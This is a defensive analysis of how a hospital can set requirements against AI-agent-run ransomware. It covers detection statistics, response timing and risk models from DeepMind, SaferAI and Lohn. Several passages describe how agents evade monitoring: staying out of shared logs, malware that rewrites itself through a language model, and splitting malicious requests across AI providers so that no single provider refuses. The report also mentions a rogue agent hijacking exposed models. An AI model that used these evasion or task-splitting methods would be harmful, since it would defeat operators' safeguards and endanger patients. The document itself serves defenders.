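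Government guidance rarely comes in this form. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating agents to limit the damage from failures and using multiple independent monitoring systems. It gives no figures for either, which is understandable in advice for thousands of different organisations. The hospital can use such advice as a list of things to consider but has to supply its own numbers.

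### Allowing for repeated attempts

An agent can retry with little effort, so a test of one attempt may be a poor guide to what it can achieve over a weekend of attempts. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For example, if each attempt to get into the hospital has a 2% chance of success, the agent's chance of getting in over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

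This formula is easy to misuse. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied language models' repeated attempts at maths problems, and repeated attempts to get models to answer harmful requests. The formula held for each individual problem or request, but average success across a whole set usually rose much more slowly, because a few very hard cases took many attempts.

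Suppose the 2% is an average over many hospitals, where the agent has a 10% chance per attempt at the one in five with a weakness and no chance at the others. After 100 attempts, the agent has almost certainly broken into the weak hospitals, but the average chance of a break-in across all hospitals is only 20%, far below 87%. Neither figure is much use to a hospital that doesn't know whether it has the weakness, so it has to test its own systems.

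Evidence from hijacking tests fits this pattern. NIST recommends testing attacks over multiple attempts because the results may be more realistic. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that repeating attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, two attempts would have raised the rate to 82%, and further attempts would have brought it close to 100%, so some attacks were probably much harder than others. These percentages don't carry over to misuse, where the criminal runs his own agent.

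Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice the attacker. Suppose that after each failed attempt there is a 5% chance that the hospital notices the criminal and shuts him out for good. On any attempt he then has a 2% chance of getting in and a 4.9% chance of being shut out (5% of the remaining 98%). His overall chance of getting in is about 2 ÷ 6.9, or 29%, instead of 87%. The 29% figure assumes he stays shut out, and it climbs back towards 87% if his agent can return from another address.

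### Checking that layers really add up

The hospital has an alarm at each of the five stages, and each alarm detects 30% of attacks. If the alarms are independent, an attack gets past all five with a probability of 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the hospital detects about 83% of attacks.

But if all five alarms read the same activity log on each computer, none of them can detect an agent that stays out of that log. In the worst case, all five miss the same attacks, and the hospital detects only 30% of attacks, the same as with one alarm.

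*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) gives the exact relationship for two detectors. The chance that both miss an attack is the product of their individual chances of missing it, plus a covariance, which measures how far they tend to miss the same attacks. Two of the hospital's alarms, each missing 70% of attacks, would both miss 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% if their misses were independent. If they have identical blind spots, the covariance is 0.21 and both miss the same 70%. If their blind spots overlap as little as possible, the covariance is −0.09 and both miss the same 40%.

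In some experiments with software that different teams had written for the same job, the covariance was far larger than the product because the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Strigini therefore advise choosing a second detector that is good at catching what the first misses, rather than simply buying the two with the best individual scores.

To apply this advice, the hospital needs results for each kind of attack, because an average can hide a serious gap. Suppose two kinds of attack are equally common, and each alarm detects 60% of the first kind and none of the second. Each alarm then detects 30% of attacks on average. Together, the five alarms detect 99% of the first kind but still none of the second, or about half of all attacks. A criminal who discovers this will use only the second kind. The hospital should therefore require that each listed kind of attack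 set off at least one alarm that doesn't rely on the computer's own log. Testers can check this by switching the log off.

### Limiting false alarms

An alarm that goes off constantly would pass every test so far. The hospital also has to limit false alarms, and the limit is much stricter than most people expect.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* considers a small network that records a million events a day. It assumes two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records, so 20 of the million events are malicious. Suppose the hospital has the same traffic and an alarm that detects every malicious event but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it raises 20 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are real.

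If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the false ones take 83 hours a day, the work of about ten people. Grouping related records reduces the workload. If ten records make up one event, the hospital has about 100 false alarms and two real ones, but still only 2% of the alarms are real.

The alarm already detects everything, so raising the share of alarms that are real means reducing the false-positive rate. At a rate of one in 100,000, the hospital would have ten false alarms a day, and two-thirds of its alarms would be real. Even if detection then fell to 70%, 58% of the alarms would be real.

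Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms computer security staff will tolerate. Studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that they stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. Many organisations see fewer than the two intrusions a day he assumed, and on a day without an intrusion every alarm is false.

The requirement should therefore state a maximum number of false alarms per day, and the hospital should test the alarm on a month of its own ordinary traffic. A supplier's test data can be very misleading. If half of the events in a test are attacks, 99.9% of the alarms raised will be real, even though the false-positive rate is still 0.1%.

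### Racing the attacker

The hospital has to detect the intrusion, decide whether it is real (triage) and cut off the computer (containment) before the agent spreads:

detection time + triage time + containment time < time the attacker needs to spread

CrowdStrike (2026), a company that sells security software, reports that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to spread after first gaining access, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. A hospital that times its own response from when the alarm sounds will leave out the detection time and overestimate its speed.

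Suppose the hospital needs 4 minutes for detection, 15 for a person to do the triage and 3 for containment. The total of 22 minutes is less than the average criminal needs to spread, but many criminals are faster. At three in the morning, when the person on call has to wake up, triage might take 40 minutes. An agent that can spread in ten minutes would do so before the hospital could contain it, even during the day.

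Detection alone uses 4 of the 10 minutes, so hiring faster staff won't close the gap. The hospital has to let software do the triage and containment. If both together then take one minute, the total is 5 minutes. That is still far too slow to stop an intruder who spreads in 27 seconds. Against such an intruder, the hospital has to rely on measures taken in advance, such as removing the routes between office computers.

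### Limiting wrongful shutdowns

Automatic containment makes false alarms dangerous to patients. With 1,000 false alarms a day, the software could cut off half of the hospital's computers by evening, causing disruption close to what the criminal intended. This could happen even with the software and the medication system each working exactly as designed. The Australian guidance recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for examining a system as a whole, because of risks like this that come from the interaction between parts.

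The hospital therefore needs a limit on wrongful shutdowns, for example ten a week. It could meet this limit by acting only when two different warning signs appear on the same computer. If each sign has a 0.1% false-positive rate and the two are independent, both appear by mistake about once in a million events, or seven times a week.

Requiring both signs means the hospital will miss more attacks. If each sign appears in 90% of attacks, both appear in only 81%, which is too few for the 95% requirement. To meet it, each sign would have to appear in about 97.5% of attacks. Waiting for the second sign also takes time. If it adds 3 minutes, the total rises from 5 minutes to 8, which is within the limit but close to it. If some ordinary activity, such as a software update, tends to produce both signs, there will be far more than seven wrongful shutdowns a week.

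Making each mistake less harmful may be easier. The software could block a suspicious computer from connecting to other office computers but leave its access to the medication records open. A nurse could then keep working through a false alarm, so the hospital might tolerate more false alarms and could use a more sensitive trigger. But an intruder on that computer would also keep the nurse's access to the records, so the hospital still needs its spare copy.

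The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends human approval for agent actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system. It also says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. The hospital can follow both recommendations by having managers approve automatic containment in advance for ordinary office computers and requiring a person to approve it for anything connected to a patient.

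The software should also have a cap on how many computers it can cut off at once, because a criminal who learns what triggers it could set it off deliberately. A cap of 20 would stop him from using the software to shut down the whole hospital. But his agent could set off 20 false alarms and then spread while the software waits for approval to cut off more. When the software reaches the cap, it could make the medication records read-only, so that nurses can still look up doses but nobody can encrypt the files. The hospital would have to test this too, since nurses also need to record the doses they give.

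### Keeping the assumptions with the requirements

Each of these requirements rests on an assumption that could be false. To make such assumptions explicit, Haley and colleagues write an argument that the system meets its requirement, then list "rebuttals", conditions under which the argument fails. For each rebuttal, the team either changes the system to deal with it or accepts the assumption that the condition won't occur.

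In the air traffic project, the team found 12 rebuttals, including that an aircraft might deliberately broadcast a false position. The team proposed calculating the position independently, from the times at which the signal reached several receivers. This led to new rebuttals, such as that a small plane carrying the transmitter could fly beside a large one, which could then leave unnoticed. Specialists sometimes failed to question an assumption because the equipment had always behaved that way, so it helped to have outsiders who asked why, as a nurse could for the hospital.

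Assumptions about what agents can do need the most frequent checks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit research group, that AI's software-engineering capability has doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate it grows about sevenfold in a year, so an annual review could come far too late. The hospital should also decide in advance what would show that an assumption has failed, and revise the requirement as soon as that happens. Its record might look like this, again with illustrative figures:

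| Scenario | Assumption | Requirement | Test | Sign that the assumption has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent guesses a staff password | It needs many tries, which the hospital can see | Block logins after 3 failures on one account, or 50 an hour across all accounts | Try many passwords on one account, then a few on many accounts | An intruder logs in at the first try with a stolen password |
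| The agent spreads from an office computer | Spreading takes at least 10 minutes | Block connections to other office computers within 10 minutes in 95% of attempts | 59 timed runs without a failure, some at night | A test agent or real intruder spreads in under 10 minutes |
| The agent avoids the alarms | The alarms have no shared blind spot | Each listed kind of attack sets off an alarm that doesn't use the computer's own log | Run each kind of attack with the log switched off | Staff discover an intrusion that set off no alarm |
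| False alarms hide a real one | The hospital records about a million events a day | At most 10 false alarms a day | One month on ordinary hospital traffic | Traffic doubles, or staff close alarms without reading them |
| The software cuts off the wrong computer | Nurses can work safely on a partly blocked computer | At most 10 wrongful shutdowns a week, and none on patient equipment without approval | A month in which the software only logs what it would have blocked, then a supervised trial on one ward | A block delays a patient's dose |
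| The agent encrypts the records and backups | It can't reach the spare copy | Restore the medication records within 4 hours | A timed restoration onto clean computers | Someone finds a network connection to the spare copy |

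## Which stages of an attack should defenders address first?

The hospital now has six requirements and probably can't afford to meet them all this year. It could start with the stage where AI helps the criminal most, but nobody knows which stage that is. Researchers at Google DeepMind looked for the stages that cost attackers most and asked whether AI could make them cheaper. SaferAI, which researches AI risk management, estimated how much AI adds to the yearly harm from attacks and which stages account for the increase.

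DeepMind's team highlighted reconnaissance, evasion (avoiding detection) and persistence (keeping a foothold after the victim restarts a computer or changes a password). SaferAI's team found most uplift in three different stages: initial access, execution (getting malicious code to run) and impact (the final damage, such as encrypting files).

### Where attackers spend their money

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could make expensive stages of an attack much cheaper. Finding an unknown vulnerability, for example, can take an expert months, which keeps most criminals from trying. The DeepMind team wants to track the price of a basket of attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

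The method has four stages, and the first is to fill the basket. The team analysed over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued, together with records of real break-ins. It then picked attack types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. There are seven:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
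- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web form
- zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page that other people visit

Because the 12,000 cases are attempts, they are better evidence of what attackers wanted from AI than of what they got.

In the second stage, the team looks for bottlenecks. Ten of Google's offensive security specialists reviewed 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet, NotPetya and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. For each phase, they estimated the days of work and direct expenses a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. The researchers priced the work at a salary of $500,000 and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

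| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |

One very expensive case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, raises the last share. Without it, actions on objectives average 11%.

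These shares limit how much an attacker can save when one phase becomes cheaper. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, split in these proportions. An AI system that made installation free would save the attacker about $3,000, while one that halved the cost of weaponization would save about $18,000. Even if weaponization were free, each attack would still cost $64,000, so the same budget would pay for only about 1.6 times as many attacks. Reconnaissance would then make up 30% of the remaining cost, and the analyst would have to rank the phases again.

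The averages describe famous attacks, many of them by states, and may not apply to the criminal attacking the hospital. He can rent ready-made ransomware, so weaponization may take him very little effort. Anyone using this method for an ordinary organisation would need to repeat the survey with ordinary attacks.

The third stage is to test AI systems on the bottlenecks. A test can measure how long the system takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user needs and whether it can repeat the task against many targets. In the fourth stage, the researchers combine such measurements into a cost differential, which is how much a particular model changes the cost of an attack for the attacker. If an expert needs ten days for a phase and an agent can do it in an hour for $50, the differential for that phase is almost the expert's whole fee. Rodriguez and colleagues published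 a heat map of likely savings by attack type and phase, but did not estimate the savings in money.

### What the first tests found

The team used 50 hacking challenges that the company Pattern Labs had kept private, so they were unlikely to be in a model's training data. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental Google model at the time, solved 11 of the 50: two trivial ones, four of the eight rated Easy, four of the 28 rated Medium and one of the 12 rated Hard. It could issue only 30 commands per challenge, and it often mistyped them or kept trying small variations of an approach that had already failed.

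That score is out of date. Current models such as GPT-6.2 Astra can get through the hardened Zero Energy network on their own, so defenders should no longer count on an agent mistyping its commands.

The team based its advice more on the results by skill. Gemini succeeded in 40% of attempts at operational security, which includes avoiding detection, 30% at developing malware, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. The team concluded that AI evaluations had concentrated on exploitation and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and persistence, where AI showed significant potential.

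The evidence for prioritising evasion, reconnaissance and persistence is uneven. The 40% success rate supports the point about evasion, but there were only 50 challenges spread over several skills, so a few more successes could change how the skills rank. Gemini was poor at reconnaissance, so the argument for prioritising it depends on its 19% share of the cost and on attackers' evident interest in using AI for it. Persistence mostly belongs to the installation phase, which accounts for just 3% of the cost, so an agent that is good at it would save an attacker little money. It might still make the attack more likely to succeed, which a method based on costs will tend to miss.

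### From attack steps to yearly harm

SaferAI's method includes the chance of success. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the expected yearly harm from one type of attack is:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose ten criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is 10 × 20 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $10 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 20%, the harm rises to $20.7 million, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 2.07. Four increases that don't look alarming individually would together more than double the harm.

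The SaferAI team built nine such models, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state's top cyber unit. They divided each attack into ATT&CK tactics and kept the ones whose failure would stop the attack. They estimated a baseline for attackers without useful AI, mainly from published data on past attacks, and then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability.

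They defined that ability using the benchmarks Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. An estimator might have to say how often attackers would get into a company's network if their AI could solve a particular BountyBench task and all the easier ones.

The most detailed example is a ransomware attack by a ten-person group on a company with 75 to 250 employees. The group gets in through a vulnerability in a system connected to the internet, then steals data as well as encrypting it. The baseline is 10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. The 6.4% chance of success comes from multiplying the chances of the separate steps:

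| Step | Chance of success without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | Most that AI could multiply the baseline by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and preparing tools | 100% | not estimated | 1.00 |
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 1.67 |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 2.00 |
| Privilege escalation (gaining an administrator's powers) | 70% | 76% | 1.43 |
| Discovery (mapping the network) | 85% | not estimated | 1.18 |
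| Lateral movement (spreading to other computers) | 65% | 70% | 1.54 |
| Collection of data | 90% | not estimated | 1.11 |
| Command and control | 90% | not estimated | 1.11 |
| Exfiltration (sending the data out) | 85% | not estimated | 1.18 |
| Impact | 80% | 82% | 1.25 |

The last column is 100% divided by the baseline. To save effort, the team did not ask for new estimates where the baseline was already 85% or more.

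Human experts worked on this scenario only. Nine of the 43 invited took part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For each factor and each level of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between them. That came to 50 sets of estimates per expert, so repeating the study for all nine scenarios would have taken a lot of time and money.

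Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the AI estimates in the table, and those for the other eight scenarios, by answering as five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. A human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The team combined the estimates using Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picked one estimator at random, drew a value for each factor from the range that estimator considered plausible, and multiplied the values together. It did this 100,000 times for the ransomware scenario. The resulting spread of possible yearly harms shows how unsure the estimators were.

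### What the estimates suggest

With the best AI of October 2025, expected harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The amateur phisher gained the most, but AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

Expected harm fell in two scenarios, espionage by a top state unit and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead or slow down a skilled team. Murray and colleagues also found the estimates flawed because the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average even where it predicted little change. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign, in which agents carried out most of the operation, is a further reason to doubt that AI hinders state hackers.

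The summary of results lists execution, impact and initial access as the tactics with the most uplift, while the detailed results add lateral movement and privilege escalation. The uplift for each tactic varied between scenarios, and in some, initial access was less likely to succeed with AI.

Part of the ranking may reflect how often each step succeeds without AI, since steps that often fail have more room for uplift. In the ransomware scenario, execution and initial access fail most often. Execution succeeds half the time without AI, so AI could at most double its success rate. Collection already succeeds 90% of the time, so AI could raise its rate by at most a ninth. Baseline success rates can't explain why impact ranks so high across the scenarios, since impact already succeeds 80% of the time in the ransomware scenario.

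The ranges are very wide. For the ransomware scenario with 2025's best AI, the most likely yearly harm was about $103 million, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. The similarity between the $103 million and the baseline of $102 million doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the baseline multiplies the best guesses, while $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution with a much higher average. The team measured uplift by comparing averages.

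The estimates also need updating. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted, and the best system the team knew of solved 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. The team also estimated the harm from AI that could reliably do all the tasks in both benchmarks. For the ransomware scenario, the estimate of the most likely harm roughly doubled, to $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

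Current AI systems are probably much closer to that second setting. An agent that can complete Zero Energy without help should find most of Cybench's puzzles easy, though completing it is weaker evidence of how the agent would do on BountyBench, which requires finding flaws in real code. A defender using these models today should start from the saturated figures. There is no setting above them, so the two benchmarks can't be used to estimate the effect of further improvement in AI.

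### Do the two lists conflict?

Most of the apparent conflict arises because the teams measured different things. DeepMind's team was partly describing which stages evaluators had neglected, and those stages are not necessarily the ones with the most uplift.

SaferAI's ransomware model also could not have shown uplift in any of the three areas that DeepMind's team emphasised. It fixes reconnaissance at 100%, because a victim can hardly stop an attacker from scanning its public systems and an attack doesn't begin until the attacker has found a target. It leaves out persistence because a fast attacker may not need it. It has no separate step for evasion because succeeding at execution and the other steps already includes avoiding detection. An improvement in an agent's ability to hide malicious code from antivirus software would therefore appear under evasion in DeepMind's results and under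 execution in SaferAI's.

Better reconnaissance should appear in SaferAI's formula as more attempts or a better choice of victims. The teams may really disagree about the number of attempts. If AI makes reconnaissance and weaponization much easier, attackers should be able to make many more attempts, but in SaferAI's results, the number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for a change in harm. The simulated experts' stated reasons were that more attempts would attract police attention and that attackers would run short of infrastructure.

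The GTG-2002 extortion campaign, in which one criminal with an agent attacked many organisations within a month, supports DeepMind's view. But it is only one case, and Anthropic caught him, as the simulated experts would have predicted. To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many attempts the same groups made before and after they adopted agents. That is hard to find out because attackers rarely publish their failures.

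### What the exact numbers are good for

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They published the numbers anyway so that experts can see exactly where they disagree with each other, which is difficult when everyone just calls the risk "high".

An expert can dispute one percentage in the estimate of ten ransomware groups without disputing the whole model. The team started with about 700 criminal partners of ransomware suppliers and assumed that 200 were ten-person groups. They assumed that 40% of those groups attack companies of the right size, 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in by exploiting a vulnerability. This leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten. But other sources they cite found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Replacing the second 40% with 83% would give about 19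 groups and nearly double the estimated yearly harm.

A rough check suggests that the baseline is not wildly wrong. If everyone in the ransomware trade earned about as much as the members of these ten groups, ransom payments would total around $600 million a year, and the actual total for 2024 was $813 million, according to data the team cites. This check doesn't test the estimates of what AI adds.

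Those estimates are the weakest part. On the ransomware scenario, the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in harm could be more than ten times larger. If the language model's estimates were similarly conservative in the other eight scenarios, the results for those scenarios are too low. The human estimates also had errors. One expert estimated that attackers with AI would do three times worse on one factor than attackers without it, apparently having ignored the baseline.

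The benchmarks are also a poor match for some steps. To estimate whether AI would help criminals negotiate a ransom, the team had to use Cybench, partly because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well the attackers could encrypt the files. Many of the human experts found it hard to use results on such puzzles to estimate how much AI would help with a negotiation.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) examines these difficulties after a workshop with 22 experts. It is partly a self-assessment, because several SaferAI researchers co-wrote it. One problem is that most such models treat the steps of an attack as independent, when an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose half of attackers have an agent that succeeds 90% of the time at each of two steps, and the other half have one that succeeds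 10% of the time. Each step succeeds 50% of the time on average, so multiplying these averages gives a 25% chance of completing both. The true figure is 41%, because the attackers who pass the first step are mostly those with the better agent.

SaferAI's team partly dealt with this by asking experts for the chance that each step succeeds if the one before it did. In the example, the right answer for the second step is 82%, so the chance that both steps succeed is 0.5 × 0.82, or 41%. But experts have to make that adjustment in their heads for every step.

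Jackson and colleagues also warn that these models may give only a lower bound on risk, since they cover a few of the many possible scenarios. Nobody can validate a model of catastrophic attacks against real cases, because those attacks haven't happened. When a language model estimates the danger of language models, it may have the same blind spots as the systems it is assessing.

Still, choosing what to defend first doesn't require an accurate total. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give different estimates of the yearly damage and still rank one measure above another. For a hospital, that shared ranking is more useful than a precise dollar figure. A regulator setting a limit on acceptable risk also needs an accurate total, which these models can't yet provide.

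### From uplift to a choice of defence

SaferAI's formula multiplies the chances of success at each step, so halving any one of them halves the expected harm. The hospital should therefore compare measures by how much each one reduces a step's chance of success for its cost. The stage where AI helps attackers most may not be the best place to spend the money.

Suppose the hospital uses the ransomware table as a starting point and can afford one of three measures, all at the same price. The effects are invented:

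| Measure | Step affected | Change in that step | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 6.4% |
| Patch exposed systems faster | Initial access | 60% to 45% | 4.8% |
| Remove routes between office computers | Lateral movement | 65% to 26% | 2.6% |
| Filter outgoing traffic | Exfiltration | 85% to 68% | 5.1% |

Removing the routes is the best choice here, even though the execution stage has more room for uplift. The order would be different for a hospital that rarely patches its systems, because its first patches would help much more than the ones considered here.

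Uplift estimates help check whether a measure will keep working. Suppose a better agent raises the chance of initial access to 77% and usually finds another flaw when the hospital patches one quickly. Faster patching might then reduce that chance only to 70%, cutting the overall risk by 9% instead of 25%. A better agent gains much less if an office computer really has no route to its neighbours. Agents have moved through Zero Energy's stronger security controls, so SaferAI's simulated experts now look too confident in thinking that no AI, however capable, could overcome a properly divided network. The hospital should therefore test the division with a current agent before relying on it.

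The ransomware scenario covers only criminals who exploit a vulnerability, about 29% of cases by the figure the team used. Faster patching does nothing against a criminal who buys a stolen password. Both kinds of criminal need to spread through the network and encrypt the records, so dividing the network and keeping a backup out of reach protect against both. This is a good reason for the hospital to spend money on defences against the later stages once the basic patching is done.

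Even if AI helps attackers most with reconnaissance, the hospital can't stop an agent from scanning the internet or reading its staff pages. But it can take unnecessary systems offline, so that a scan finds less to attack. The benefit would appear at the next stage, initial access.

Rodriguez and colleagues suggest another way to judge a defence, by how much time and money an attacker who uses AI would need to get past it. Some defences work mainly because getting past them is tedious. A human intruder who faces two weeks of work to get through a maze of old systems might try somewhere else, while an agent might get through it overnight for the price of the computing. The hospital should reassess these defences first, because it may be relying on them without having written them down.

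## What do attacks run by agents demand of detection and response tools?

A hospital can divide its own network and protect its own backup, but it depends on AI developers to close the accounts of criminals who rent their models, and on cloud companies to switch off the servers that run the criminals' agents.

The researchers who defined the HACCA sort the work of all these organisations into four layers. Delay means slowing the spread of dangerous AI systems to attackers, defend means hardening possible targets, detect means finding an attack, and disrupt means interfering with it. A tester can't check an aim this broad, so each layer needs requirements. With illustrative figures, they might include:

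| Layer | Who must meet it | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | AI developer | Nobody, including an employee, can copy the model out of the data centre in under six months |
| Defend | Hospital | Patch or disconnect any internet-facing system within three days of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it |
| Detect | Hospital | Raise an alarm within one minute when anyone uses a decoy staff account |
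| Disrupt | Cloud company | Cut off a server within 30 minutes of confirming that it is running an attack, without interrupting other customers |

The developer could meet the first requirement by capping how much data can leave its network each day. A trained model's files are often terabytes in size. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy 2 terabytes, and by then a better model might have replaced the stolen one.

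The requirements to patch and to cut off servers are much stricter than common practice. Verizon's 2024 review of data breaches found that organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were exploiting. Attackers began exploiting newly published flaws after about five days. Anthropic's response to the GTG-1002 espionage campaign took roughly ten days.

### The case for putting detection first

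In May 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues argued that governments and companies should prioritise detection, mainly because other measures depend on it. A cloud company can't cut off an attacker's server until somebody has found it, and a hospital can't adapt to a new kind of attack it hasn't noticed. They also said that researchers know very little about how to recognise attacking agents, and that governments have almost no data on how common such attacks are.

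Those last two points are good reasons to fund research, but they matter less to the hospital. Removing the routes between its office computers makes it safer whether or not anyone knows how many agents exist.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues call their strategy detection-in-depth. Some tools would check who is entering a system, others would watch what happens inside it, and others would combine evidence from many organisations. If an agent gets past one tool, another might still detect it.

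### Why agents are hard to detect

Much security software looks for signatures, such as a known malicious file or a server address from an earlier attack. This works only if attackers repeat themselves. In 2025, Google documented PROMPTFLUX, malware with instructions for a language model to rewrite the malware's entire code every hour. Other security software learns what is normal on a network and flags departures from it. An agent can keep its activity below the threshold for an alarm, or use the same administrative tools as the target's own AI agents.

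Defenders can respond by looking for actions that the attacker can't avoid. A ransomware agent can change its code every hour, but it still has to encrypt files. Agents may also behave in ways that identify them. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) examines how to fingerprint the model and supporting software behind an attack. If this works on agents that are trying to hide, defenders will have signatures again, at least until attackers change models.

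Agents can also spread an attack across several providers. A criminal might ask one company's model to summarise the hospital's web pages, another's to explain an error message and a third's to write a script that copies files. Each request looks harmless, and no company sees all three. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which splitting the work between two models produced malicious code 43% of the time, compared with 3% for a single model. The intruder in the Mexican government networks used both Claude and GPT models. If a criminal runs an open model on his own machines, no provider sees any of the requests.

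An attacker may not need his own machines, so an investigator who traces the attack may find only another victim. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that searched for exposed language models to hijack and recruited other agents to mine cryptocurrency.

The third difficulty is that agents can attack many targets at once. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* points out that most threat models assume skilled attackers are scarce. Even with poor defences, a software company with 50 employees has been fairly safe from experts because they had more valuable targets. Plentiful expertise would remove that protection. It would also strain the bodies through which organisations warn each other. Most of these cover one industry or one country, so a warning from a hospital might not reach a water company that the same agent is attacking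 that afternoon.

### How much does better detection help?

Mittelsteadt and colleagues support their case with a mathematical model by Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) notes that conventional automated attacks are all alike, so a defence that stops one copy of a worm usually stops every copy. He asks what happens if AI makes each attempt different.

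In his simplest version, an attempt succeeds only if it gets past all *n* defences, each of which fails with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*

If ten defences each fail 43% of the time, independently of one another, one attempt has about a 0.02% chance of getting past all of them, and five attempts have about a 0.1% chance of at least one success. If the defender adds ten more independent defences of the same quality, attackers need about 4,600 times as many attempts to have the same chance. A fairly small number of weak but independent defences can therefore hold off a very large number of attempts.

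The claim about detection comes from a version in which attackers learn. Once an attacker breaks a defence, it stays broken for him until the defender notices him, throws him out and repairs everything. If each try at a defence succeeds with probability *p*, he will fail (1 − *p*)/*p* times on average before he breaks it. Each failure gives the defender a chance *d* of noticing him. For *A* attackers, Lohn puts the chance of at least one breach at:

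1 − (1 − (1 − *d*)^(*n*(1 − *p*)/*p*))^*A*

His example has 100,000 attackers and 15 defences. Each defence takes an average of 20 tries to break, and the defender notices 5% of failures. To get through all 15 defences, an attacker fails an average of 15 × 19 = 285 times, and the chance that the defender misses all 285 failures is about one in 2.2 million. Across all 100,000 attackers, the chance of a breach is about 4%. Doubling the detection rate to 10% lowers that chance to about one in 100 million.

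These results are too optimistic, because the formula assumes that every attacker has average luck. Some attackers will break a defence on their first try, and with 100,000 of them, the outcome depends on the luckiest. On any try in the example, an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking the defence and a 4.75% chance of failing and being noticed. The chance of breaking it unnoticed is therefore 5 ÷ (5 + 4.75), or 51%. About one attacker in 22,000 would break 15 defences in a row this way, so four or five of the 100,000 would probably get through.

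| Change to the example | Chance of a breach, Lohn's formula | Chance of a breach, allowing for luck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 99% |
| Notice 6% of failures instead of 5% | 0.2% | 67% |
| Notice 10% of failures | 1 in 100 million | 1.2% |
| Double the tries needed to break each defence | 1 in 100 million | 0.9% |
| Double the number of defences | 1 in 50 million | 0.02% |

Even when the model includes luck, doubling the detection rate makes a near-certain breach unlikely, but raising it from 5% to 6% leaves the defender in serious trouble. Detection has no special advantage in the model. Doubling the number or the strength of the defences helps about as much in Lohn's formula, and doubling their number helps most once luck is included.

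Detection has one clear advantage over simply building stronger barriers. If nobody notices its failed attempts, an agent that learns will eventually get through any defence it has some chance of breaking.

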